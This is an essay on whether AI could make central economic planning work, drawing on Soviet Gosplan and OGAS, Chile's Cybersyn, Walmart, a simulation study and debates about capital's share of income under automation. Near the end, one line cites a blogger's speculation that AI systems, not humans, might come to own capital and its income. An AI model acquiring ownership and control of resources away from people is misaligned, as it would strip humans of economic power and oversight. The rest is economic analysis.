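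The 2026 preprint *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* applies similar reasoning to today's large AI models. It argues that these models compress patterns from economies that markets have already coordinated, and so depend on knowledge they could not have generated. It also argues that they lack information about opportunity costs, meaning what people would have given up for the alternatives, because only competitive bidding reveals it. However, an AI that conducts its own trials is no longer limited to patterns in old data. The preprint also analyses 127 AI-based companies from 2022 to 2024 and finds that dependence on one model provider and frequent changes of strategy help to predict which companies survive. All 127 operated in markets, so their survival rates don't show how a planner would have done.

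Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that people still have an advantage in rare situations with few precedents and in learning from a few examples. They consider this kind of advantage temporary. These objections are much weaker against a superintelligence.

### Objections that would survive superintelligence

Some obstacles, such as communication delay, would remain however intelligent the planner was. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a rover on Mars has to make many decisions without waiting for Earth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention share trading and military drones as cases where even milliseconds matter. Delay is a good reason to let local machines make their own decisions, but it matters little for slow decisions such as where to build a steelworks. It is also no reason for the local machines to have separate owners.

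Conflicting aims are a more serious obstacle. Even a superintelligence would need an objective, and whoever controls it may have terrible aims. Writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, the economist Daron Acemoglu discusses the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as he could, so the famine did not result from a failure to compute the right allocation. Better planning tools would have made seizing the grain easier.

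Advanced AI would only partly remove the incentive to send planners false reports. A superintelligence with sensors in every factory could check how many machine hours were available. If copies of one AI ran all the factories and shared its aims, they would also have no reason to lie to one another. But consumers would still have a reason to exaggerate how badly they wanted a house by the sea. One remedy, which economists call a Groves mechanism, is to charge people for the cost their requests impose on everyone else. People would then gain nothing by exaggerating, but the charge would be very similar to a price.

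Austrian economists go further and hold that only choices reveal preferences. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) sets this out as a logical system. Each person ranks their goals, but an observer can learn about the ranking only from what the person does, and today's ranking need not resemble tomorrow's. In practice, people's tastes are fairly stable. Shopkeepers' forecasts would be worthless if past choices were no guide to future ones, and they plainly aren't. A superintelligence might predict people's tastes better than they could themselves. Where it failed, it could let people shop with money or coupons, as Mises allowed. The objection therefore supports keeping markets in consumer goods, but has much less bearing on who owns the factories.

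Martinelli sets planners a stricter standard. In a town of 1,000 people, he says, the plan must give each person the exact car, or other product, that they would have bought in a free market. A free market meets this standard by definition. A planner that gave most people a car they liked, at a lower cost, might still be the better choice.

Marginal Revolution's *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (2018) argues that a planning AI could never catch up with a modern economy, an objection that does not depend on human abilities. Companies and individuals use AI to make their own decisions, so the planner would have to predict all the other AIs, and the economy becomes more complex as computing power grows. The post grants that today's computers might be able to run a small economy of the year 1800.

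The post assumes that no AI will be far ahead of the others, which may be false, and that the other AIs will keep making independent decisions. A planner that had replaced the market would control most of those AIs and would not have to guess what its own factories were about to do. The objection is strongest against a government that tries to steer an economy full of private AI systems. In that case, it would apply even to a superintelligent planner, provided that the private systems were superintelligent too.

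In *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks AI would lack the necessary data. He concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict even the most complex systems, but thinks nobody could collect or process that much information. He is probably right, but investors in a market cannot predict such systems either.

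### A contest between simulated economies

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) compares planners and markets in simulated economies with 150 sectors, 140 firms and ten regions. The planner receives an imprecise signal of what people want, calculates how much every sector must produce to supply both consumers and the other sectors, and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, firms adjust their output and prices over ten periods in response to shortages and surpluses. A third system, the "meta-market", adds stronger arbitrage and hedging. The program scores each system on 11 kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution, and combines the scores into a single loss, where a lower number is better.

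| | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss in ten training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Mean loss in five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Unmet essential demand after a fuel shock | 0.077 | 0.781 | 0.672 |

The planner won in every economy the program tried and under every weighting it tried for the 11 failures. It also won five contests in which a search procedure looked for conditions that would hurt the planner, such as corrupted data or bureaucratic delay.

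Fernández Salguero then explains why these results do not show that planning is better. The planner uses the table of which sectors supply which, while the market firms never have to buy inputs, so the two don't use the same technology. In a typical run, 40.7 per cent of the sectors have no firm, about what we would expect if 140 firms were scattered at random over 150 sectors. In a real market, the chance of profit would draw firms into the empty sectors. The program also fixes the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, even though Stalin's government committed severe violations in Ukraine under central planning.

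The simulation also does not resolve the problem of false reports. Lying gave no advantage in a separate experiment on incentives, but Fernández Salguero notes that the penalties were designed to deter one particular kind of exaggeration and are not a Groves mechanism. The simulation models innovation only as a penalty, with no new products for either side to discover. It is still useful because researchers can now change these rules one at a time and see when the planner starts to lose.

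### Could planning be mathematically impossible?

Komendarczyk and colleagues approach the question with a logical system that has five kinds of object (actors, actions, goals, things and times) and six basic relations, such as "this actor performs this action at this time". From these they derive some of Mises's claims, including that every choice has an opportunity cost. Deriving the law of diminishing marginal utility, according to which each extra unit of a good serves a less urgent goal, requires five further assumptions that Mises left unstated. A computer has checked that the basic system is consistent, using a model of Robinson Crusoe alone on his island.

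Their result on planning is an outline for later work, and the computer check does not cover it. The planning problem is to decide, for any economy and any target, whether some feasible allocation of resources would meet the target. They say that once they add production to the system, they can construct an economy that imitates any given computer program. A method that solved the planning problem for every economy could then determine whether any given program eventually stops running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, so the planning problem would be undecidable.

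Komendarczyk and colleagues say the result does not cover an omniscient planner, such as a god, but it would apply to a superintelligence, which still has to run algorithms on physical machines.

Even so, the result would rule out very little. It concerns whether a single method could work for every conceivable economy, including ones built to behave like computer programs. A real planner has only one economy to plan. If it chooses among a finite number of plans for the next ten years and can calculate what each would produce, it could in principle check them all. That might take far too long, but the obstacle would then be computing time, not undecidability. Markets are physical processes too, so there is no obvious reason they would solve a problem that no computer can.

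### AI agents as traders

AI could strengthen markets instead of replacing them. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that companies exist because using the market takes time and money. People have to find each other, haggle and write contracts. Suppose two neighbouring cafés with different owners could save £3 a day by sharing a delivery van. If it takes their managers half an hour a day to agree on times and divide the cost, they won't bother. A chain that owned both cafés could order them to share. But if each café had a software agent that could negotiate the arrangement in a second, for a fraction of a penny, the cafés could share the van and keep their separate owners.

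This matters for the café model, in which managers can deal with one another only through headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig defend a central hub partly because it needs far fewer connections. Ten shops need ten links to a hub but 90 links to one another. That advantage shrinks as links become easier to set up. Suppose headquarters makes effort 1.5 times as productive in a ten-shop chain, which is above the threshold of 1.24. If trading agents made independent managers 25 per cent more productive, the gain from headquarters would fall to 1.2 times, below the threshold. Central ownership might still be better, but that would no longer follow from the formula.

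Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) predicts that millions of AI agents will buy and sell in the economy, helping to form prices that nobody can foresee. The Cosmos Institute essay describes a more ambitious proposal by Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute. Companies often charge by subscription or by the hour because measuring whether the customer benefited is too expensive, and large suppliers can offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts. Competing AI intermediaries could each represent many consumers, judge how well a service worked for them, and pay the supplier accordingly. A gym might then earn more from members who got fitter than from members who forgot to cancel.

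The essay objects that someone has to define a good outcome, and that people would end up choosing among AI systems' rival theories of what is good for them. This is a real worry for therapy or education, but much less so for a boiler repair, where the customer mainly cares whether the boiler still works at the end of winter.

Easier negotiation would not make negotiators honest, either. If a seller would accept £40 and a buyer would pay £50, both gain from a deal at £45. But each agent has a reason to hide its limit, and if both hold out too long for a better price, the deal falls through. Misreporting harms markets as well as plans, and agents that can haggle faster may also be better at bluffing.

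The agents might not be very independent in any case. In his Project Syndicate article, Acemoglu warns that a few large companies lead AI development and that much of humanity could get its information from the same model. If one company's model advised both the buyer and the seller, ownership would still be dispersed, but the decisions might in effect come from a single model. Acemoglu concludes that keeping decisions decentralised may now require regulation, which Hayek's admirers have usually opposed.

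The state-owned AI ventures that Trammell and Patel imagine could also trade cheaply, but this would not resolve Mises's doubt about prices between businesses with the same owner.

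## What happened when governments and large firms planned by computer?

Governments and companies have tried planning on a large scale, though without anything close to a superintelligence. The Soviet Union planned its economy for about six decades, mostly by hand, and Chile spent two years building a computer system for its state-owned factories. Large American retailers have used computers to direct their shops since the 1980s. The retailers have done much better than the two governments, though at a much easier task.

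### How Gosplan matched supply with demand

Gosplan, the Soviet State Planning Committee, had to match supply with demand for thousands of goods without using prices to do it. Linz, in *Material Balances*, gives the equation that planners tried to satisfy for each good:

output + stocks + imports = use by industry + use by households + exports

Planners first sent each enterprise a provisional output target. The enterprise replied with a list of the inputs it would need, and planners then adjusted the quantities until supply and requirements matched on paper.

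Suppose factories ask for 125,000 tonnes of steel and only 115,000 are available. In a market, the price would rise. Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, usually approved less than the factories had asked for, according to *Soviet Planning* (1982) by Kushnirsky, who worked at one of Gosplan's research institutes for almost 14 years before emigrating. All of Gosplan's departments used the same norms for how much of each input a product required. If the norm was two tonnes of steel per tractor, a ministry that lost 10,000 tonnes would plan for 5,000 fewer tractors. The farms expecting those tractors would then need new plans too, and so on through the economy.

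Gosplan prepared more than 2,000 of these balances for 1981, when the economy had roughly 10 million distinct products. Most balances therefore covered a whole group of products, such as rolled metal. A plan could balance on paper even when factories received the wrong kind of product within a group. Kushnirsky says the factories then used whatever was available, which raised costs and lowered quality.

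Gosplan's researchers did have better tools. One was the input-output table, which records how much each industry uses of every other industry's product, so planners can trace the effects of a change. In 1972 and 1973 Gosplan asked all the ministries for the necessary figures. The ministries' institutes calculated them by dividing the inputs each ministry was requesting by the output it hoped to plan for. The figures therefore mostly repeated the ministries' requests, and they became useless whenever Gosplan changed a target. Gosplan considered the project largely a failure. It never put the results of any mathematical modelling directly into its plans, so linear programming was barely tested there.

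### Why managers hid what they could do

Soviet managers could earn bonuses of up to 60 per cent of their monthly wage for meeting output targets, which planners set high relative to what a factory could produce. Linz explains that managers responded by ordering more materials than they needed and reporting less capacity than they had.

Suppose that planners add 10 per cent to whatever capacity a factory reports. A manager who admits she can make 1,000 tyres a month gets a target of 1,100, which she can't meet, so she gets no bonus. If she reports 900, her target is 990 and she can meet it. The country loses at least ten tyres a month, and the planners don't learn the factory's true capacity.

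Soviet enterprises had to request metals 125 days before the start of the year, but most received their orders only about a month before it, according to the CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), a study by an outside contractor. Even an honest manager had to guess how much metal those orders would require, so asking for extra was a sensible precaution.

The choice of target also caused problems. Until 1965 the main target was the gross value of output, which included unfinished goods. Kushnirsky notes that an enterprise could meet it by finishing too few products and piling up half-made ones. A reform that year replaced gross output with sales revenue, but managers still had good reason to keep their targets low.

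Output targets also discouraged new products. The economist Joseph Berliner's explanation, summarised in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001), is that changing a production line temporarily slows output and so puts the manager's bonus at risk. One organisation that made two-thirds of Soviet oil-field equipment turned its research facilities over to ordinary production when demand for drilling rigs was high.

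### The network that nobody would pay for

Victor Glushkov's proposed computer network, called OGAS from its Russian initials, was meant to give the planners better information. P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, a page compiled partly from Wikipedia, describes a computer centre in Moscow connected to up to 200 regional centres and 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Glushkov put the cost at no less than 100 billion roubles. The CIA study puts all spending on computing in the Soviet economy between 1966 and 1985 at 24.5 billion.

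OGAS probably faced obstacles besides cost. The army's reluctance to share information with civilian planners had helped defeat a similar proposal in 1959. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, was an important opponent when the leadership refused to fund OGAS on 1 October 1970. The statistics office was in charge of the project, and according to the P2P Foundation, Garbuzov saw the project as a threat to his ministry. The statistics office had also competed with Gosplan for control of an earlier version.

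According to the CIA study, the Communist Party congress of 1971 approved the OGAS concept, but according to the P2P Foundation page, it endorsed only local systems. The difference may not matter much, because the country mostly got local systems. The historian Slava Gerovitch writes in Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015) that each ministry built its own system, incompatible with the others, to protect its power. He also reports that the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to 800 billion by the mid-1980s. The later figure would be about eight documents a day for every Soviet citizen, so it may be wrong, and if it is right, it must include much more than letters and forms.

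In a history of the Soviet networks excerpted in e-flux, Benjamin Peters contrasts this rivalry with the cooperation and state subsidies behind ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet. "The capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists," he writes. His explanation seems better than blaming Soviet backwardness in general, since poor hardware does not explain why a finance minister would fight the statistics office.

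Still, the most widely used mainframes broke down about once a week. By the mid-1980s only 8.4 per cent of industrial enterprises had a computer system for management, although about a third of those with more than 500 employees had one. Most of these systems did little more than accounting.

A television factory in L'vov had one of the best computer systems. It could monitor production closely enough to schedule supplies to the minute, but the authorities still planned deliveries only to within three or four months. The system hardly reduced the factory's lost working time. The factory's manager could not use the information to place an order, as a Western manager could have, because there was no supplier to order from.

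### What the growth figures show

Allen reproduces these estimates of average yearly growth, in per cent:

| | 1928–40 | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Capital | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Labour | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Productivity | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

"Productivity" here means the growth in output that is left over after allowing for growth in capital, labour and land.

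Planning worked fairly well in the early Soviet Union, where the task was simply to move idle workers into factories and build more factories. By Allen's account, the Soviet economy was arguably the second most successful in the world between 1928 and 1970, after Japan's. In his simulations of the 1930s, two policies account for almost all the growth in industrial capital. One put steel and machinery back into making more steel and machinery, and the other gave factories enough credit to employ people who would otherwise have had little to do. Forcing peasants onto collective farms, which led to famine, added only about 8 per cent to the capital stock of 1939.

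The later collapse in growth is harder to explain. Many specialists blame poor incentives to innovate, but Allen replies that those incentives had been in place for decades and did not suddenly change around 1970. The objection is good but not conclusive. An economy with more kinds of product is harder to plan, so the same institutions might have worked in 1950 and failed in 1975.

Allen blames terrible investment decisions after the supply of spare workers ran out, along with the diversion of research to the military. He thinks the factories largely carried out their plans. If he is right, the managers' tricks mattered less than most people suppose, but his account still counts against central planning, because when a single authority makes the large investments, there are no rival investors to bet against its mistakes.

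*The Soviet Economic Decline*, by the economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, offers another explanation. They argue that machines were a poor substitute for workers, so each additional machine added less to output than the one before. Productivity growth could then have been roughly constant, because the fall in the table depends on assuming that machines could replace workers more easily. They also find that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and human capital. But Beare, in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, identified an error in their study and reports that correcting it changes the results substantially. Easterly and Fischer published a reply, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on the ranking.

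None of these figures say much about planning by *computer*, which most Soviet enterprises never had.

### Chile's Cybersyn

Chile came closer to testing planning by computer. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government invited Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, to design a system for coordinating the industries it was nationalising. Under the system, called Cybersyn, factories sent production figures by telex to Santiago, where software checked them for unusual changes. A factory would get some time to deal with a problem before the system alerted anyone higher up. Beer's team also built an operations room where officials could follow the economy on screens.

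Cybersyn's best-known success came in October 1972, when truck owners opposed to Allende went on strike and threatened to cut off supplies. Officials used the telex network to find out where goods were running short and which roads and trucks they could still use, then sent the trucks where they were most needed. This mostly shows that fast messages help a government in an emergency, since people made the decisions and the software for monitoring factories mattered little. It is unclear how much the network contributed to the outcome, because the strike ended after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

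FEE's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), a commentary from a free-market organisation, counts Cybersyn as a failure because shortages and black markets spread while it was being built. But it also mentions that the government had imposed price controls on thousands of goods, which would cause shortages with or without a computer. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before it had run the state industries in normal conditions for long, so we can't tell whether it would have worked.

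### Planning inside companies

Companies have had longer to experiment with planning by computer. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields built a system that used live forecasts of customer numbers to tell each shop when to mix dough and bake, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan" (quoted in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig).

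Walmart did something similar with far more products. In 1987 it began linking its shops to headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, through the country's largest private satellite network at the time, which let headquarters see sales of each item as they happened. By 1991 a system called Retail Link was generating replenishment orders for each shop and sharing the sales data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters decided which items each shop would stock and how many of each.

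In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski use such companies to argue for socialism. They argue that Walmart and Amazon are as large as some national economies, and that their departments move goods according to a central plan instead of buying and selling from one another. If planning on this scale works for shareholders, they conclude, it could work for everybody else. They contrast these companies with Sears, whose chairman, Edward Lampert, split the retailer into units that had to compete with one another. The units fought over resources, and Sears went bankrupt in 2018. But Sears was already losing customers to Walmart, so its internal market may have contributed less to the bankruptcy than Phillips and Rozworski suggest.

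Their argument does disprove the claim that no central office could keep track of thousands of shops and millions of deliveries. Hayek's example of the local person who knows about spare stock looks dated now that databases record that stock.

The usual reply, which Davidson makes about companies in general, is that Walmart can plan only because outside markets supply it with prices. A book reviewed in The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can’t Calculate* draws on the economists Ennio Piano and Louis Rouanet to argue that a company also needs outside prices to decide what to plan and what to buy. Walmart can compare the cost of running its own trucks with the cost of hiring someone else's, but an organisation that owned every truck could not make that comparison.

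Companies can also go bankrupt. Walmart outlasted many other chains, so its record is evidence of how well the best corporate planners do, but very little evidence about the average one. Soviet factories rarely faced the risk of bankruptcy, because the state gave them credit to meet their targets. A socialist economy could close its worst planning offices, but somebody would have to identify them without market profits as a guide.

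If central planning gives companies an advantage, we would expect the companies that use it to grow. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig collect evidence that they have:

| United States | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Single-shop retailers' share of retail sales and employment | About a half (1977) | About a third (2007) |
| Share of retail spending going to retailers with fewer than 100 employees | Over a half (1982) | About a quarter (2017) |
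| Four largest retailers' share of the sector | Under 15% (1970s) | Over 40% (2025) |

Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Companies that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

These trends fit the theory but do not prove it. Chains also gained from cheap imports and bargaining power over suppliers, and some companies may have bought more computers because they were already successful. Most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas, so a town might have as many competing shops as before.

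AI has only begun to take over the planning itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention Project Vend, in which Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 make every key decision for a small shop. The shop lost money after some very bad choices, but Sonnet 3.7 is far weaker than the models of late 2026.

### Do governments plan with AI today?

The FEE commentary of March 2026 uses Chile as its main example and names no government that now uses AI to plan production. This doesn't show that none does, because the commentary is a short opinion article rather than a survey, and a ministry might not publicize such a system.

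China is the obvious place to look for central planning by AI, because it still issues five-year plans and its state owns many large companies. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 encourages businesses and public bodies to adopt AI, but this does not necessarily mean that AI decides how much steel each factory receives. Only that kind of use would be evidence about central planning.

### Which failures could better AI fix?

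Lack of computing power is the easiest problem to fix. In the mid-1970s Glushkov estimated that managing the Soviet economy took about 10¹⁶ calculations a year. A person without a machine could do about a million a year, so the job would have needed 10 billion people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say modern supercomputers can exceed 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, Glushkov's calculations would take ten seconds, though finding the *best* plan would take far longer.

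AI could also supply much of the information that Gosplan lacked. Soviet factories' databases often did not match the stock on their shelves, but cameras and sensors could now check that stock. Planners could track each grade of steel separately instead of combining all grades into one balance. They would still have trouble with facts that do not exist until people make a choice, such as whether anyone wants a new product.

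Bad incentives are harder to fix, because they affected the planners as well as the managers. A radio factory in Barnaul had one of the Soviet Union's most widely publicised computer systems and sent its ministry accurate reports of what it needed, but the ministry cut its requests anyway. If a ministry cuts every request by a fifth, a factory that needs 100 tonnes has to ask for 125. An AI that knew the true figure could make both the padding and the cuts unnecessary, but only if the ministry agreed to use that figure. Other ministries insisted on plans that a computer had already shown to be impossible.

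Better AI would change political aims least. When goods ran short, Soviet planners kept prices fixed and let low-priority sectors go without, usually those that supplied consumers. The plan for 1971 to 1975 promised that output of consumer goods would grow faster than output of the means of production, but Kushnirsky reports that the attempt failed. Better tools could have given the leadership more refrigerators or more tanks for the same effort, but the leadership would still have decided which to produce.

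## Would nearly all income go to the owners of capital?

Suppose private ownership survives, either because planning still works badly or because no government tries it. The share of income going to owners of capital in developed countries has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent, even though each worker now uses far more machinery than a century ago. That share could rise well above 40 per cent if the machinery no longer needed workers.

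### Why more capital has raised wages

Trammell and Patel use hammers to explain how saving affected wages in the past. A third hammer is less useful than the first two to someone with two hands, so each extra hammer earns its owner less. Hands become more valuable because there are plenty of hammers for them to hold. In the same way, when rich people saved and invested, they pushed down the return on capital and pushed up wages.

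Owners as a group can even end up with less income this way. Imagine that a few people own all the oases in a desert and sell the water. One owner who digs a new oasis will earn more. But if they all keep digging, they will have far more water to sell, and the price can fall so far that their combined income is lower than when they started.

Economists often represent this with a production function:

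Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines and firms then use about 5 per cent more machines per worker, σ is 0.5. If they use about 20 per cent more, σ is 2.

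If firms pay for capital and labour according to what the last unit of each adds to output, then

capital income ÷ labour income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^ρ

Suppose the capital share is one third, so that the ratio of owners' income to workers' income is 0.5, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ratio falls to 0.05, so the capital share falls to 0.05/1.05, or about 5 per cent. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and the ratio rises to 0.5 × √10, or about 1.58, so the capital share rises to 1.58/2.58, or about 61 per cent. If σ is exactly 1, the share stays at one third.

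| Effect of ten times as much capital per worker | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share (initially 33%) | 5% | 33% | 61% |
| Income from each unit of capital | Falls by 98% | Falls by 78% | Falls by 46% |
| Owners' total income | Falls by 80% | 2.2 times as high | 5.4 times as high |
| Wages | 2.0 times as high | 2.2 times as high | 1.7 times as high |

Wages rise in every column, so a falling labour share does not have to make workers poorer. But this example changes only the amount of capital. A new technology that reduced the weight on labour, 1 − a, could lower wages.

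### Was Piketty wrong about the past?

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that σ has been above 1 for hundreds of years. If so, saving by the rich raises the capital share, and inequality tends to grow until something like a major war interrupts it. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel wrote that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

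One of their arguments is that inventors have mostly tried to get more out of each worker, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. Suppose an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same work. Making the robots 1 per cent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 per cent better, so we would expect inventors to concentrate on the robots.

The history of economic growth is also evidence that machines can't yet easily replace workers. If they could, an economy could grow just by building more machines, and each improvement in technology would permanently raise the growth rate. Instead, the most advanced economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries.

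Many studies have also estimated σ directly. In *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. Trammell and Patel cite the review as robust evidence that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two methodological problems.

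In the example above, ten times as much capital would reduce the capital share to about 28 per cent if σ were 0.9, and to about 0.2 per cent if it were 0.3. No country's capital share has collapsed as in the second case, even though capital per worker has grown enormously. The usual explanation is that technology has let each worker use more machines, so capital has grown much more slowly relative to what workers can do with it. To estimate σ, researchers therefore have to separate the effect of more capital from the effect of better technology, and Knoblach and colleagues find that the estimates disagree mainly because researchers model technology differently. The exact value of σ is uncertain, but the evidence that it has been below 1 is fairly strong.

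Piketty's evidence comes from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than they had before or have now. Capital's share of income dipped too, though its scarcity should have raised that share if σ were below 1. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. They also suggest that the wars may have left workers with fewer machines than they could use, so for a while new machines hardly lowered the return on old ones.

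Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, makes a more detailed case against Piketty, based on what owners have left after replacing worn-out capital. If $100 of machines earn $15 a year but lose $10 in value, the owners keep $5. If the owners then buy another $50 of machines and the return before depreciation falls from 15 to 12 per cent, their gross income rises to $18, but the machines now lose $15 a year, so they keep only $3. Piketty's account requires σ to be above 1 even after depreciation, which is a much harder condition to meet.

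Rognlie then looks at the net capital share of income in seven large developed economies between 1948 and 2010. Housing's part rose from about 3 to 9 per cent of income, while the rest of the private sector's part fell from 23 to 20 per cent. Housing therefore accounts for the whole long-run increase. Outside housing, the share fell steeply in the 1970s and later recovered, but the value of capital did not move with it. In the United States, most of the fall and recovery came from changes in how far firms could set prices above their costs.

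Rognlie attributes much of the rise in housing income to scarce land and expensive construction. Owners gained because there was too little housing, whereas Piketty's theory requires them to gain by accumulating more capital. This is good evidence against Piketty's account of the past, but it is less reassuring about the future, because scarcity could raise owners' share of income even if accumulation alone didn't.

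### Would the share rise all the way to 100 per cent?

Past estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, reflect the machines in use at the time. Knoblach and Stoeckl find in their survey that σ depends on many technological and institutional factors, so there is little reason to expect it to stay fixed. If robots could do the work that machines now need people for, a shortage of workers would no longer limit the usefulness of additional machines. Trammell and Patel conclude that robots would stay useful as they multiplied, and that the share of income going to their owners would approach 100 per cent.

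In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will make it easy to substitute capital for labour and raise capital's share of income. But he argues that this share could level off at 60 or 80 per cent, and he thinks labour's share could reach zero in only two ways.

One is for machines and people to become perfect substitutes. Even then, if a robot that does the same job costs $5 an hour, an employer would still pay a person up to $5. Albrecht's claim that labour would be worthless however much capital there was therefore seems too strong. Wages would become a negligible share of income only if robots became very cheap or very numerous.

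The other way is for capital to keep growing without limit, so that income from capital far exceeds wages. People will keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting. Albrecht puts the reward for waiting at 3 to 5 per cent a year. Depreciation could be about 30 per cent a year for cutting-edge AI hardware, mostly because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. For capital to keep growing, it would then have to earn about 33 per cent a year, however much of it there already was.

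The production function shows why σ above 1 is not enough for nearly all income to go to the owners of capital. Owners must also be willing to keep investing as the return falls. With σ at 2 and an initial capital share of one third, the return on capital never falls below a third of its starting level. Suppose $100 of machines initially adds $45 a year to output. However many machines people build, $100 of them will always add at least $15 a year. If owners require $33 a year for each $100 they invest, they will stop adding machines when the return falls to that level, and capital's share of income will settle at about 45 per cent. If they require only $8, they will keep adding machines indefinitely, and the share will approach 100 per cent.

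The answer therefore depends on the return owners need, and Albrecht's figure of 33 per cent may not last. Chips become obsolete that fast only while much better ones keep arriving. If progress slowed, owners would mainly have to cover physical wear, which Albrecht suggests might be 5 per cent a year. Adding 3 per cent to compensate them for waiting gives the $8 in the example. If progress continued, each year's savings would buy more capable machines, so useful capital could keep growing even as old machines lost value.

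Returns could also be much higher than they are now. A robot factory that could build a copy of itself every year would earn a return of roughly 100 per cent a year, far more than Albrecht's 33. Albrecht is right that accumulation would slow if such factories ran short of land or energy, as they eventually might. But the income would then go to whoever owned the land and energy, rather than to workers.

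Albrecht's objection is strongest for the decades before full automation, when machines might replace many workers but still depend on others. It is much weaker as an argument that labour would keep a large share of income after that.

The capital share could also include income that goes to AI systems rather than people. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but doubts that humans would still own the capital. If AI systems came to own it, the capital share could reach 100 per cent while human owners received almost nothing.

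### What would people still pay other people to do?

Labour could also keep its share of income if customers cared whether a person did the work. Imas begins *What will be scarce?* with Starbucks, which has had the technology to automate its cafés for years. The company tried running them with fewer workers and more machines, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop.

Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, expects spending to shift towards what he calls the relational sector, where a human's involvement is part of what customers buy. The sector includes therapy, teaching, nursing, hospitality and handmade goods. He compares this to the shift away from farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and less than 2 per cent today. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much of it, and they spent the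 money they saved on other things. According to a 2021 study Imas cites, rising incomes explain more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices explain the rest.

He also has evidence from an experiment in which he and a colleague asked people to bid for art prints, varying how much AI had contributed and whether the print was the only copy. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21 per cent to one made by AI. This suggests that people see anything made by AI as easy to reproduce. The experiment is weaker evidence about nursing, where patients care mostly about getting better.

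Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, but argues that it will not fall to zero. Trammell replies in the comments that rich people already spent more than poor people on performers in the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero, because people kept inventing other things to buy. Trammell gives an example in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a discussion hosted by Patel. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago predicting that automation would give people all the yurts, yogurt and horses they could use, and that they would therefore spend the rest of their money on singers.

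Imas thinks singers are the wrong comparison. An AI might handle a doctor's paperwork and diagnoses, but patients might still pay extra for a person to deliver the news and support them. He notes that relational jobs already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But many of those jobs exist because no machine can yet do them as well, so the number doesn't measure how many customers would pay for a human once a machine was just as good. Imas says economists lack that data and calls for surveys to collect it.

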